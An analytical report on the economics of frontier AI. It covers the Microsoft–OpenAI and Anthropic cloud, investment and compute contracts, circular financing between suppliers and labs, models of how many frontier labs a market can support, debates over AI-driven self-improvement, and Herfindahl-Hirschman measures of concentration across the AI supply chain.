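By 2025 both companies had reasons to change the agreement. OpenAI wanted more compute than Microsoft was willing to build, and Microsoft did not want its rights to depend on the opinion of OpenAI's board. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply new capacity that January, keeping only the right to match other suppliers' offers. The restructuring in October went much further:

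- Microsoft received about 27% of OpenAI's new for-profit company, a stake then worth about $135 billion.
- OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right to match other offers.
- A panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI.
- Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even after AGI. Its rights to confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.
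- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft could pursue AGI by itself or with other partners.

In April 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI revised their deal again. OpenAI may now sell all its products through any cloud, although they normally appear on Azure first. Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, regardless of its technical progress. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

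The most important AGI clause in the industry has therefore lost most of its force. The companies now use dates and dollar amounts instead of a threshold that nobody could define precisely. This change probably removed a dangerous incentive, because OpenAI can no longer save billions of dollars in revenue-share payments by announcing AGI early. It also weakened the nonprofit's original protection, since Microsoft can now use models that OpenAI develops after reaching AGI.

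OpenAI used its new freedom to find other suppliers. It signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon in November 2025 and added $100 billion to it the following February, when Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, $35 billion of it conditional. So Amazon, which the FTC had studied as Anthropic's partner, now finances and supplies both leading independent labs.

AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), based on an investors' tracker of compute contracts, puts OpenAI's total at $730.4 billion in November 2026, including about $300 billion with the software and cloud company Oracle. The tracker counts contracts at face value, even those that set only an upper limit. Most of OpenAI's contracts have no public cancellation terms, so it could owe much less than this total if it needed less compute.

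### Anthropic's shareholders and their conditions

Anthropic had to disclose far more when it sold shares to the public, although it redacted chip prices and several targets. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its strategic partners mainly hold Class N shares, which have the same financial rights as the shares sold to the public but almost no votes. These shares generally become voting shares if the holder sells them to an unrelated buyer, so Amazon could sell voting power that it cannot use itself.

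The contracts also cap Amazon's stake at 12% and Google's at 14.99% (Zinner, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, 2026). But each investor can waive its own cap, so the caps do not protect Anthropic against an investor that wants more shares. Anthropic expected Amazon to hold 14.7% and Google 13.7% after the share sale (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*, 2026). Amazon's expected stake is above its cap, presumably because Amazon waived it.

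Google and Amazon have both promised Anthropic more money, but on different conditions. In March 2026 Google bought about $10 billion of non-voting shares in Anthropic and agreed to provide up to $20 billion more by the end of 2030. Anthropic can request the additional money only if it meets conditions in certain compute agreements with other companies and reaches revenue targets. If it misses a target, Google can defer the part tied to revenue. According to Zinner, Anthropic says it has exceeded the targets in the past, and it had not drawn any of the additional money by the end of June.

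Amazon bought about $5 billion of Anthropic shares in April and offered up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for compute capacity under their commercial agreements. Amazon's condition is therefore tied to growth in the supply relationship, while Google's is tied to commercial success.

Amazon has so far gained more from its older investments in Anthropic than from the cloud deal. It still holds $6.2 billion of interest-free loans that did not convert into shares because of the 12% cap. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that Amazon valued these loans at $146.2 billion on 30 September and its whole position in Anthropic, for which it had paid roughly $13 billion, at $238.7 billion. The gain is about twice the $110 billion that Anthropic has promised to spend on Amazon's cloud over ten years, and most of that spending will go toward the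 cost of providing the service.

### What Anthropic has promised to buy

Anthropic's commitments total $895.4 billion and include very different kinds of contracts. The minimums below for the three large clouds come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The SpaceX and additional TPU figures come from Zinner, and the figure for Akamai, a smaller cloud company, comes from Cape Fear Advisors.

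| Supplier | Amount | Period | What happens if Anthropic needs less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | 2026–2033 | It pays the shortfall |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | 2026–2036 | It pays the shortfall |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | 2026–2033 | It still owes the minimum, but can cancel capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Either side can leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
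| Google and others, additional TPUs | $125–150 billion (estimate) | 2028–2031 | The amount depends on delivery and deployment; not in the $895.4 billion |
| Akamai | About $11.6 billion | Seven years | Not stated |

The three large clouds' minimums come to $276.2 billion, or 31% of the total. Except for the undelivered Microsoft capacity, Anthropic can end these contracts early only if the supplier seriously breaches them and does not fix the breach. The SpaceX contract's headline value is almost as large as Google's, but it commits Anthropic to much less. Anthropic expects to pay the full rate of about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026. If it left as early as the terms allow, around the middle of 2027, it would pay roughly $20 billion over those months, about a sixth of the headline figure.

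Anthropic can afford the bills for now. Sean calculates that $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September, slightly more than the company's annualized third-quarter revenue. Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments before its public offering raised another $81.3 billion. Together, these sums would cover about three years of payments at that level without any revenue, but the payments will probably rise as suppliers deliver more capacity, and Anthropic also has other costs.

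### Selling through the suppliers

The clouds have also become essential to Anthropic's sales. 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* gives figures from a confidential draft of the prospectus that Reuters obtained. Sales through Amazon and Google rose from 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025. With Microsoft's marketplace included, the share was a reported 48% in the first half of 2026. Revenue from these sales has grown greatly even as the share's rise has slowed.

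Reuters estimated that Anthropic paid Amazon and Google about $351 million in distribution fees in 2025, or 16 cents for each dollar of sales through their clouds. That seems a reasonable price for access to their customers. At the end of 2025, they were also responsible for collecting 60% of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic. Anthropic warned investors that cloud providers can see its prices and contract terms, which might influence how they allocate compute or promote its models. Anthropic's warning is close to the FTC staff's concern about sensitive information.

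### Suppliers that finance their customers

Chip companies and data-centre builders help the labs pay them in several ways. In September 2025 Nvidia announced that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. The companies never signed a binding contract for this, and in February 2026 Nvidia instead agreed to invest $30 billion as part of a larger funding round. In November 2025 Nvidia had also promised Anthropic up to $10 billion, and Microsoft had promised it up to $5 billion, when Anthropic first committed to buy Azure capacity running on Nvidia chips.

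Under an October 2025 agreement, OpenAI can buy up to 160 million shares in AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI chips, for one cent each. To buy all of them, OpenAI must install 6 gigawatts of AMD chips, and AMD's share price must reach a series of targets, the last of which is $600. At that price the shares would be worth $96 billion. The shares are like a discount on the chips, but their value grows if investors like the deal and AMD's share price rises. AMD's other shareholders bear the cost, because each would own a smaller part of the company.

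*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an agreement under which Broadcom in effect lends Anthropic the rent, accepting up to $42 billion of notes instead of cash for equipment it leases to an Anthropic subsidiary. The annual interest rate is 9%, or 13% while Anthropic is in breach, and Broadcom adds the interest to the debt each quarter. At 9%, one dollar of unpaid rent would grow to about $1.56 in five years. This is expensive borrowing for a company with so much cash, but it lets Anthropic use the chips now and keep its money for something else.

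Oracle has taken on risk by borrowing tens of billions of dollars to expand, and its lenders are relying partly on OpenAI's ability to pay. Oracle's contract with OpenAI is worth about $300 billion over roughly five years, and Oracle has to build much of the capacity before OpenAI pays for it. The contract averages about $60 billion a year, more than Oracle's entire revenue of about $57 billion in its 2025 financial year.

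Equipment makers have financed their customers before. In the late 1990s, Lucent and Nortel lent young telephone companies money to buy their equipment, then lost both the loans and the sales when many of those customers failed. AI labs' revenue is growing much faster than most of those companies' revenue did, but suppliers that finance the labs face a similar risk.

### One dollar round the loop

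When Amazon buys new Anthropic shares, it records an investment rather than an expense. When Anthropic spends that money on Amazon's cloud, Amazon records it as revenue and uses part of it to pay for chips, buildings and electricity. Amazon's cloud business has grown and Anthropic may have a better model, but the exchange has not yet brought in money from an outside customer.

If other investors then bid up Anthropic's shares, Amazon also reports a gain. In one quarter in the first half of 2026, it booked more income from its Anthropic investment than it earned from advertising (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). Such gains depend heavily on estimates. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes on the same day differed by $15.7 billion.

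Suppose a bank spends a dollar on Claude through Amazon's marketplace. At the average fee for 2025, Amazon keeps 16 cents. Anthropic counts the full dollar as revenue and the fee as a cost. OpenAI has criticised this method for making Anthropic look bigger. Sean puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs at 58 cents per dollar of revenue in the third quarter, which would leave about 26 cents for salaries and everything else. Anthropic divides the 58 cents among many suppliers, but if it bought all its compute from Amazon, Amazon would collect about 74 cents of the bank's dollar.

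The bank's dollar makes the arrangement sustainable. Critics of circular investment worry that suppliers are funding their own sales, which makes demand for AI look larger than it is. This criticism fits the early deals fairly well. The FTC study listed an $8 billion investment by Amazon in Anthropic and a publicly reported cloud commitment of at least $4 billion, which excludes whatever Anthropic promised in return for the second $4 billion. Amazon's investment could have covered the entire reported commitment.

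Anthropic's newer cloud deals are much less circular. In 2026 Google and Amazon bought about $15 billion of Anthropic's shares and offered to invest up to $35 billion more. Even if Anthropic receives all $50 billion, that would cover only 22% of the $231.3 billion it has to spend with them. The rest has to come from customers or other investors. Broadcom's notes, however, are entirely circular, because Anthropic can use them only to pay Broadcom.

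Circular financing is also risky when the demand is real. If a lab's growth slows, a supplier that has lent it money and bought its shares can lose sales, loan repayments and the value of those shares at once.

### How independent are the independent labs?

Formally, the labs have become more independent since the FTC study. OpenAI can buy from and sell through any cloud. Anthropic buys from all three large providers and several smaller ones, and it runs its models on Google's, Amazon's and Nvidia's chips, so it has already done some of the technical work that switching would require. Anthropic's largest partners have no ordinary voting rights, so none of them could dismiss Amodei or order the company to delay a product that competes with their own.

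Even without votes, a supplier can influence a lab by delivering late, offering better terms to someone else, or putting its own model at the top of its marketplace. Having several suppliers helps less when all of them are short of chips, and Anthropic's $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter showed how expensive it is to get capacity quickly. Google also has the right to defer funding, so the money could be unavailable when disappointing revenue makes Anthropic need it most.

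The relative size of the contracts also favours the largest providers. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that the average annual value of Anthropic's supply contracts equals about 4% of total revenue for Google's parent company, 2% for Microsoft and 1.5% for Amazon, but 39% for both Broadcom and Akamai and 63% for SpaceX. Anthropic probably has real bargaining power over Akamai but less over Google, because Google would remain one of the richest companies in the world without Anthropic's business and Anthropic could not easily replace Google's chips.

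These percentages understate how much the clouds now need the labs. Anthropic's minimum commitment accounts for about 19% of the future business that Amazon's cloud division had under contract in September, according to Sean, and Amazon's shares and notes in Anthropic are worth more than twice that commitment. If Amazon restricted Anthropic's compute to help its own models, it would damage the value of that stake, one of its most valuable assets. For now the shareholding probably protects Anthropic more than it threatens it, but that protection would weaken if Amazon sold its shares or developed a model good enough to replace Claude.

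The fixed payments may restrict the labs more than their shareholders do. Anthropic owes Google and Amazon its minimum payments even if it decides its next model is too dangerous to sell. It could use the capacity for safety research or serving older models, but its revenue depends heavily on new ones. A long delay would leave it paying for capacity meant to support growth it had postponed.

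## Why might frontier AI support only a few firms?

A company that wanted to join Anthropic and OpenAI at the frontier would need chips and data centres on a similar scale, and it would have to pay for much of this before it had a competitive model to sell. Industries with such large upfront costs tend to end up with few firms. But AI also has unusually strong forces working against concentration, because a given level of capability keeps getting cheaper and rivals soon learn how the leader achieved it.

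### Expensive to train, cheap to run

Training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion do. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, divide a developer's costs into a large fixed cost for the first stage of training, a smaller fixed cost for adapting the model to each use, and a low running cost for each answer. The average cost of an answer therefore falls as usage grows. The same model can also check code, plan a holiday and give health advice, so the developer can spread the training cost across many industries. Korinek and Vipra report that spending on compute for frontier models had roughly tripled every year for fifteen years.

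An industry is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more could. Suppose a model costs *F* to train and *c* to run for each unit of work. One lab can then supply a quantity *Q* for *F* + *cQ*, while two labs that each train a model and split the work spend 2*F* + *cQ*. By the strict definition, any training cost would therefore make AI a natural monopoly. In practice, the size of *F* relative to the market matters more. If *F* is relatively small, customers may gain more from having a second seller than the second lab spends on training.

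Tejas Narechania, a law professor, argued in 2022 that machine learning has the cost structure of a natural monopoly. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that the fixed cost of training a model is small relative to the size of the market. They put the cost of training GPT-4 at about $100 million and cite speculation that GPT-5 cost closer to $1 billion, while OpenAI expected more than $13 billion of revenue in 2025. They add that airlines and power plants also looked like natural monopolies in theory but turned out not to be.

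The comparison is too favourable because it counts only the final training run, and Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent more on experiments than on final training runs. A newcomer would also have to pay for its own failed experiments, unless it could copy what others had learned.

In *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk (2024) used a set of criteria rather than a single ratio. They fitted general criteria for a natural monopoly to the way developers produce a foundation model (a large model that others can adapt to many tasks), then applied them to the market of the time. They confined the market to pre-trained models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, which keeps the test manageable but leaves out the chips and cloud services that give some developers an advantage. Goldstein and Salib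 object that the monopoly literature, including the RAND study, predates both DeepSeek's cheap models and the shift to reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks with checkable answers.

### How many labs could a market pay for?

A simple model shows how these costs limit the number of firms. Suppose customers spend a fixed total *S* on AI, *n* identical labs sell interchangeable models, and each lab chooses how much to supply while taking its rivals' supply as given (Cournot competition). Each lab then receives 1/*n* of the spending and keeps 1/*n* of that revenue after running costs, because labs with fewer rivals can charge a higher markup. Its profit before fixed costs is therefore *S*/*n*². New labs enter as long as that profit covers the fixed cost *F*, so entry stops near *n* = √(*S*/*F*).

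The following numbers are hypothetical and assume that customers spend $200 billion a year.

| Number of labs | Price compared with running cost | Each lab's yearly profit before fixed costs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 times | $50.0 billion |
| 3 | 1.50 times | $22.2 billion |
| 4 | 1.33 times | $12.5 billion |
| 5 | 1.25 times | $8.0 billion |

If staying at the frontier costs $10 billion a year, four labs can cover their costs, but a fifth lab would lose money. If it costs $40 billion, only two can cover their costs, and the price customers pay rises from a third above the running cost to twice the running cost.

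For a given fixed cost, the number of labs the market can support grows only with the square root of total spending. If spending quadrupled to $800 billion while the fixed cost stayed at $10 billion, there would be room for eight labs, twice as many as before. If the fixed cost also quadrupled, to $40 billion, there would still be room for four.

The formula also assumes fairly gentle price competition. In late 2024, Korinek and Vipra thought the real market was closer to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of near-identical products undercut each other until the price barely covers running costs. Under pure Bertrand competition, even two identical labs could never recover the cost of training. A price war between many labs may therefore leave only a few. Korinek and Vipra describe how digital platforms lost money for years in the 2000s before their markets narrowed to one or a few winners,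 and how the hope of being among those winners had attracted so many entrants.

Labs can escape this trap if customers find it hard to leave. *Up the Stack* interprets the labs' efforts to lock in business customers as an attempt to obtain the economics of enterprise software, which has had gross margins of 75% or more for decades. Higher margins help existing labs pay for training, but lock-in also makes it harder for newcomers to win customers. Goldstein and Salib are not worried about a little market power because the prospect of profit pays for the next model, much as a patent pays for the next drug. That is a reasonable defence of having several profitable labs, but regulators would still have to determine how much profit is enough.

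### Sutton and the rising price of quality

AI labs largely choose how much to spend, whereas the example treats the fixed cost as imposed by technology. The economist John Sutton showed why this matters in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). In an industry such as salt, the main fixed cost is building a plant large enough to run efficiently. A larger market can support more plants, so the biggest firms' share can become very small.

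A larger market may not support more firms when firms can spend money to make their products more attractive, through advertising or research. A bigger market makes each improvement worth more, so firms spend more on improvements, and rivals have to match them or lose customers. The cost of staying in the market therefore rises as the market grows. Sutton compared twenty food and drink industries in six countries and found that industries with little advertising could become fragmented in large markets, while those that advertised heavily stayed concentrated.

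If each lab in the simple model spends an amount equal to 5% of customers' total spending on quality, *F* is always *S*/20 and *n* is √20, so there is room for four labs whether customers spend $200 billion or $2 trillion. Korinek and Vipra describe how rising investment needs reduce the number of AI developers that a market of a given size can support, while better models enlarge the market. They could not tell whether investment needs or the market would grow faster. Sutton's argument is a reason to expect the two to grow together, so rapid growth in AI revenue is weak evidence that there will be more frontier labs.

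The strength of this argument depends on what customers want. In later work on research-intensive industries, Sutton found that firms can survive in niches when an improvement in one line of products does little for buyers of another. Such niches are harder to find in frontier AI, because better general reasoning helps programmers, lawyers and chemists alike. Anthropic's dependence on models less than six months old suggests that customers also move quickly to better models. Specialisation may still allow some additional firms to survive, since Anthropic grew by concentrating on programmers.

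The pursuit of AGI raises the spending needed to compete, because a lab that expects AGI invests for a market that may be many times larger than today's. Its rivals have to match that spending now, using today's revenue and their investors' money. If AGI takes longer than the labs expect, the industry could end up with fewer frontier labs than its actual sales would have supported.

### Chips, researchers and learning from users

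Money alone cannot get a lab to the frontier quickly, because some inputs are scarce at any price. According to Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, one company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, another does close to 90% of the advanced packaging that AI chips need, and three make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory. Labs that signed supply contracts years ago therefore have an advantage over a well-funded lab that enters today.

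Scarce chips limit the leader as well. Goldstein and Salib use the example of a ping-pong-ball factory that can at first supply the whole world. Once demand exceeds its capacity, a second company may be able to build the next factory more cheaply than the first could. Similarly, no lab has enough chips to serve the entire market, so one that has to ration its best model leaves customers for its rivals.

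A lab's compute also helps it attract researchers, which adds to its advantage. Korinek and Vipra note that researchers prefer to work where they can run large experiments alongside other good researchers, so a new lab has to pay them a premium to move. The supply of experienced people also grows slowly because the expertise takes years to acquire. The innovation economists Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj distinguish between control of a discovery and control of the specialised assets that a competitor needs to profit from it. They expect tight control of those assets to produce a concentrated market in AI. If they are right, a lab could publish all its methods and still face few serious rivals.

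Learning from users was once the most feared cause of concentration. A popular product would collect more data, which would improve the product and attract more users. This effect seems weaker in AI than in search or social media. A ChatGPT user gains little directly when someone else joins, and Korinek and Vipra think user data are not the main source of better models. They cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that learning from data can favour the firm that is behind, if each extra piece of data is worth sufficiently less than the last. Goldstein and Salib argue that labs now compete mainly to build good virtual environments for reinforcement learning, which a lab can do without a huge number of users.

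Customers learn too, and this may matter more than what the lab learns. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) study an established developer that sells a model to a company building an application. The application company spends money adapting the model, and it learns more about getting good results from that model as more people use its product. A rival developer appears in the second of two periods. Information the first developer published makes the rival's model easier to adapt, but the application company's experience with the first model gives it a reason to stay with it.

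The first developer's best strategy depends on how strong this learning is:

- If learning is weak, it publishes everything, charges a high fee while it can, and lets the customer leave.
- If learning is stronger, it keeps the high fee but publishes less, so that switching costs more.
- If learning is stronger still, it cuts the fee and publishes somewhat more, because heavy use now will keep the customer later.

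A rule that forces the developer to publish everything can therefore backfire, because a developer that can't hope to keep the customer has no reason to offer the low introductory fee. In an extension, Xu and colleagues find that this problem can disappear when the customer's experience carries over to other models. They hold the quality of the underlying models fixed, so their results concern how a developer keeps its customers and provide little evidence about how many developers can afford to train a frontier model. Anthropic's growth recently slowed in the same quarter that many users disliked its models, which suggests that the lock-in is still fairly weak.

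### What keeps rivals close

Goldstein and Salib cite an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level of capability halves every eight months. At that rate, training a model that costs $1 billion today would cost about $350 million in a year and $125 million in two years. They argue that a railway monopoly would have mattered much less if the cost of laying track had fallen that quickly.

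But their claim that a lab can cheaply match the leader after six months needs more support than this. At that rate, waiting six months saves only about 40%. Their main example is DeepSeek's V3 model, which was better than GPT-4 and cost just over $5 million to train. V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4, however, and the $5 million leaves out the research that made the low cost possible. The example is better evidence that imitation is cheap after nearly two years than that it is cheap after six months.

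A follower can save much more if it accepts a slightly worse model. In the 2020 paper on scaling laws, cutting training compute to a tenth increased prediction error by only about 12%. Goldstein and Salib conclude that a leader can charge monopoly prices only for tasks that cheaper models cannot yet do. This seems right, but those tasks have been valuable enough to bring in most of Anthropic's revenue.

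Entry has been easy below the frontier. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that collects economic data, counted 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. Most of the 47 are not frontier labs, so this doesn't contradict the fixed-cost argument. Elon Musk's xAI is a better counterexample, because it reached third place on a ranking based on users' preferences 17 months after its founding. Korinek and Vipra take this as proof that anyone willing to spend enough can enter, though few people can spend as much as Musk.

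Labs once published most of their methods, but Korinek and Vipra note that this changed after ChatGPT's release. The secrecy now extends to evidence about safety. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. DeepSeek and other Chinese labs still publish detailed papers, which American labs can also read.

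Employees also take knowledge with them when they leave. California, where most American frontier labs are based, does not enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. Trade secret law still forbids departing employees to take files or disclose confidential methods, but a researcher who knows which experiments failed can save a new employer a lot of compute. Anthropic began with people who had learned to build large models at OpenAI.

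**Open weights** let a newcomer skip the most expensive stage of training. It can download a model, train it further for a particular purpose, and sell the result. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, has counted more than 150,000 published models derived from Alibaba's Qwen, according to Xu and colleagues. Free weights also hold down the price of any task that slightly older models could do, and the best open models are only a few months behind the closed ones. But developers may stop releasing their weights. Meta published the weights of its Llama models for years, then released Muse Spark in April 2026 without publishing its weights.

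**Distillation**, or training on a stronger model's answers, is the most direct way for a follower to reduce its costs. At Fable 5's launch price of $50 per million output tokens, a million answers of 10,000 tokens each would cost $500,000. The follower still needs chips and a capable model to train, but it gets good training examples for a tiny fraction of what the leader spent developing the stronger model.

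In February 2026 Anthropic said that the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use to build competing models.

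Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July. It also quotes an unnamed US official who said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. Their account is more plausible because Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of the 16 million exchanges to DeepSeek, which has also published original methods for training models cheaply.

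Distillation helps a follower catch up with a model that it can query, but does little to help it overtake that model and nothing to help it copy one that the leader keeps private.

### Would self-improvement widen the lead?

If AI does more of AI research, a lab with better private models can improve them faster than its rivals can. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop and think it could eventually create a large monopoly, unless further progress becomes difficult too quickly.

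Faster progress can widen a lead in capability even if the lead in time stays the same. Suppose two labs follow the same path three months apart, and automation doubles each lab's speed once that lab reaches a certain point. After both have passed that point, the follower is still three months behind, but three months now represents as much progress as six months did before. For the lead in time to grow, the leader needs an advantage that the follower does not get later, such as more chips or methods that stay secret.

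In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expect the acceleration to be very fast. They start from METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of this speedup. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, their model's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of an effect that large by November below 4%.

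They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless the industry deliberately slows down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best researchers and no AI. They also put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at 35–65%. Some of their methods extend recent trends without assuming that automation will speed up progress further, and most of these also give 2027.

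A lab that built one of the forecast systems even a few months before its rivals might gain a larger capability lead than any lab has had since GPT-4. But the forecast is about when such systems will arrive, and provides little evidence about how far apart the labs will be. Lifland and colleagues also think China could probably steal the training recipe, and perhaps the weights, for a system that an American lab builds soon. Such a theft could eliminate much of the leader's advantage, though China would still need enough chips to use what it stole.

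Karthik Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings but became more sceptical within weeks. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR measured progress in AI research, while progress toward superhuman ability in other fields may depend on slow work such as collecting data outside the lab. Six days later, Tadepalli challenged the estimate of AI's contribution in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. Researchers who work faster need more chips to test their ideas, so Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand its research compute as AI sped up its staff. After allowing for that expansion, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI.

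Tadepalli's calculation uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which the rate of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour includes work by both people and AI. With compute fixed, a lab would need about 3.5 times as much research labour to double its rate of software progress. If compute also doubled, it would need only twice as much labour. Tadepalli says the conclusion does not depend on this exact formula, but it does depend on how much research compute Anthropic actually added.

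Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes a position between the two. He thinks the doubling of speed rules out the strongest claims that a compute shortage would stop automated research from helping, but that a shortage could still slow progress later. He considers an intelligence explosion far from inevitable. If Tadepalli is right that Anthropic's research compute also grew, the doubling is weaker evidence than Davidson thinks, because nobody has yet seen what automated researchers achieve with a fixed supply of chips.

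The importance of compute affects which firms would benefit from self-improvement. By the same formula, a hypothetical company with half the leader's research labour, because its AI is worse, but four times the leader's research compute would progress about 27% faster than the leader. A limit on compute might therefore stop an independent lab from dominating the market and help a company such as Google to overtake it, but it would not help newcomers without chips. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, likewise expects no runaway acceleration from self-improvement, but still expects two or perhaps three labs to consolidate into an oligopoly with the best models and the resources to build the next ones.

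## How concentrated is AI now?

High fixed costs should leave room for only a few frontier labs, but whether AI is already that concentrated depends on the measure. Many organisations release notable models each year, but two labs earn most of the revenue among AI start-ups. Further up the supply chain, some companies have no real rivals.

### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of every firm's squared percentage market share. If four firms have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of thousands of tiny firms scores close to zero. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, about 3.3 in this example.

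US merger guidelines treat a market as highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800. Until 2023 the threshold was 2,500. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two firms' shares, so if the two smallest firms in the example merged, the index would rise by 2 × 20 × 10 = 400. The agencies presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the index by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800.

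A high index is not illegal, and it doesn't prove that firms overcharge. Akimitsu, who has applied the index to the whole AI supply chain, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that a market can also become concentrated because efficient firms win customers. The index also doesn't account for partial ownership, so it counts Google and Anthropic as separate competitors even though Google owns part of Anthropic.

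### From chip-making machines to the cloud

Akimitsu collected the following figures in July 2026, and most of them describe the market in 2025. The index for AI chips is the square of Nvidia's share, because Akimitsu gives no index for that stage.

| Stage | Largest share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | ASML, 100% | About 10,000 |
| Chip design software | Top three firms, 74% | 2,030 |
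| Manufacture of the most advanced chips | Taiwan, 92% | Not available by firm |
| High-bandwidth memory | Largest of three firms, about 57% | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| AI chips | Nvidia, 86% | At least 7,396 |
| Cloud infrastructure | Top three firms, 63% | 1,410 |

A dominant supplier can do more damage through its prices when its product makes up more of the final cost. If an input makes up 1% of a chip's cost, doubling its price makes the chip only about 1% more expensive. Akimitsu gives the example of gallium, a metal that comes almost entirely from China. Gallium is a negligible part of a chip's cost, but manufacturers that need it have to stop production if they can't get any. Nvidia's dominance can hurt the labs through prices as well as shortages, because they spend most of their money on compute.

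Nvidia's share may already be lower than 86%. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, the total computing power of the Google TPUs that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100 chips.

Cloud computing is the only stage in the table that falls below the 1,800 threshold. Its figure covers all cloud infrastructure, including capacity for ordinary websites and databases, so it is only a rough guide to the market for AI compute.

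### Why counting models understates concentration

Akimitsu concludes that the public debate focuses on model developers, the least concentrated part of the industry. The index across developers was about 490 in 2025, roughly what it would be if 20 equal firms shared the market. But that figure comes from counting 164 model releases, so a model that hardly anyone uses counts as much as one with a billion users.

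Suppose 20 developers each release five models, but one developer earns 81% of the industry's revenue and the other 19 earn 1% each. The index is 500 when calculated from releases and 6,580 when calculated from revenue.

Counting models can also hide how concentrated training compute is. Our World in Data reports that Epoch AI's database contains 1,102 notable models, but the seven with the highest estimated training compute all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. This ranking is incomplete because about half the models, including many of the newest leading ones, have no compute estimate, which may be why Anthropic is missing.

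Grouping the releases by country gives a very different result. Akimitsu finds that this index rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026, as the United States and China pulled ahead of other countries. The index probably did rise, but the 2026 figure rests on only 23 models released by July. A split of 16, 6 and 1 among three countries would give 5,539, and moving a single model from the first country to the second would cut the index to about 5,200. A safer figure comes from 2025, the last full year, when Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models and American ones 68. Those two shares alone give an index of 4,040.

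The two countries are much less equal in compute. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

### What OpenRouter traffic leaves out

Akimitsu also measures concentration by use, with data from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers reach many companies' models through one account. In July 2026 the largest provider had 19% of the traffic and every other provider had less than 16%, which gives a concentration index of 1,149. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of activity, and American developers' models for 33%.

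Other estimates of the Chinese share are lower. *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, by the venture capital firm Wing VC, gives 56% or 61% depending on the method. The asset manager Evli (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the share rose from around 20% in June 2025 to 48% a year later. All the estimates show that Chinese models have become very popular on OpenRouter.

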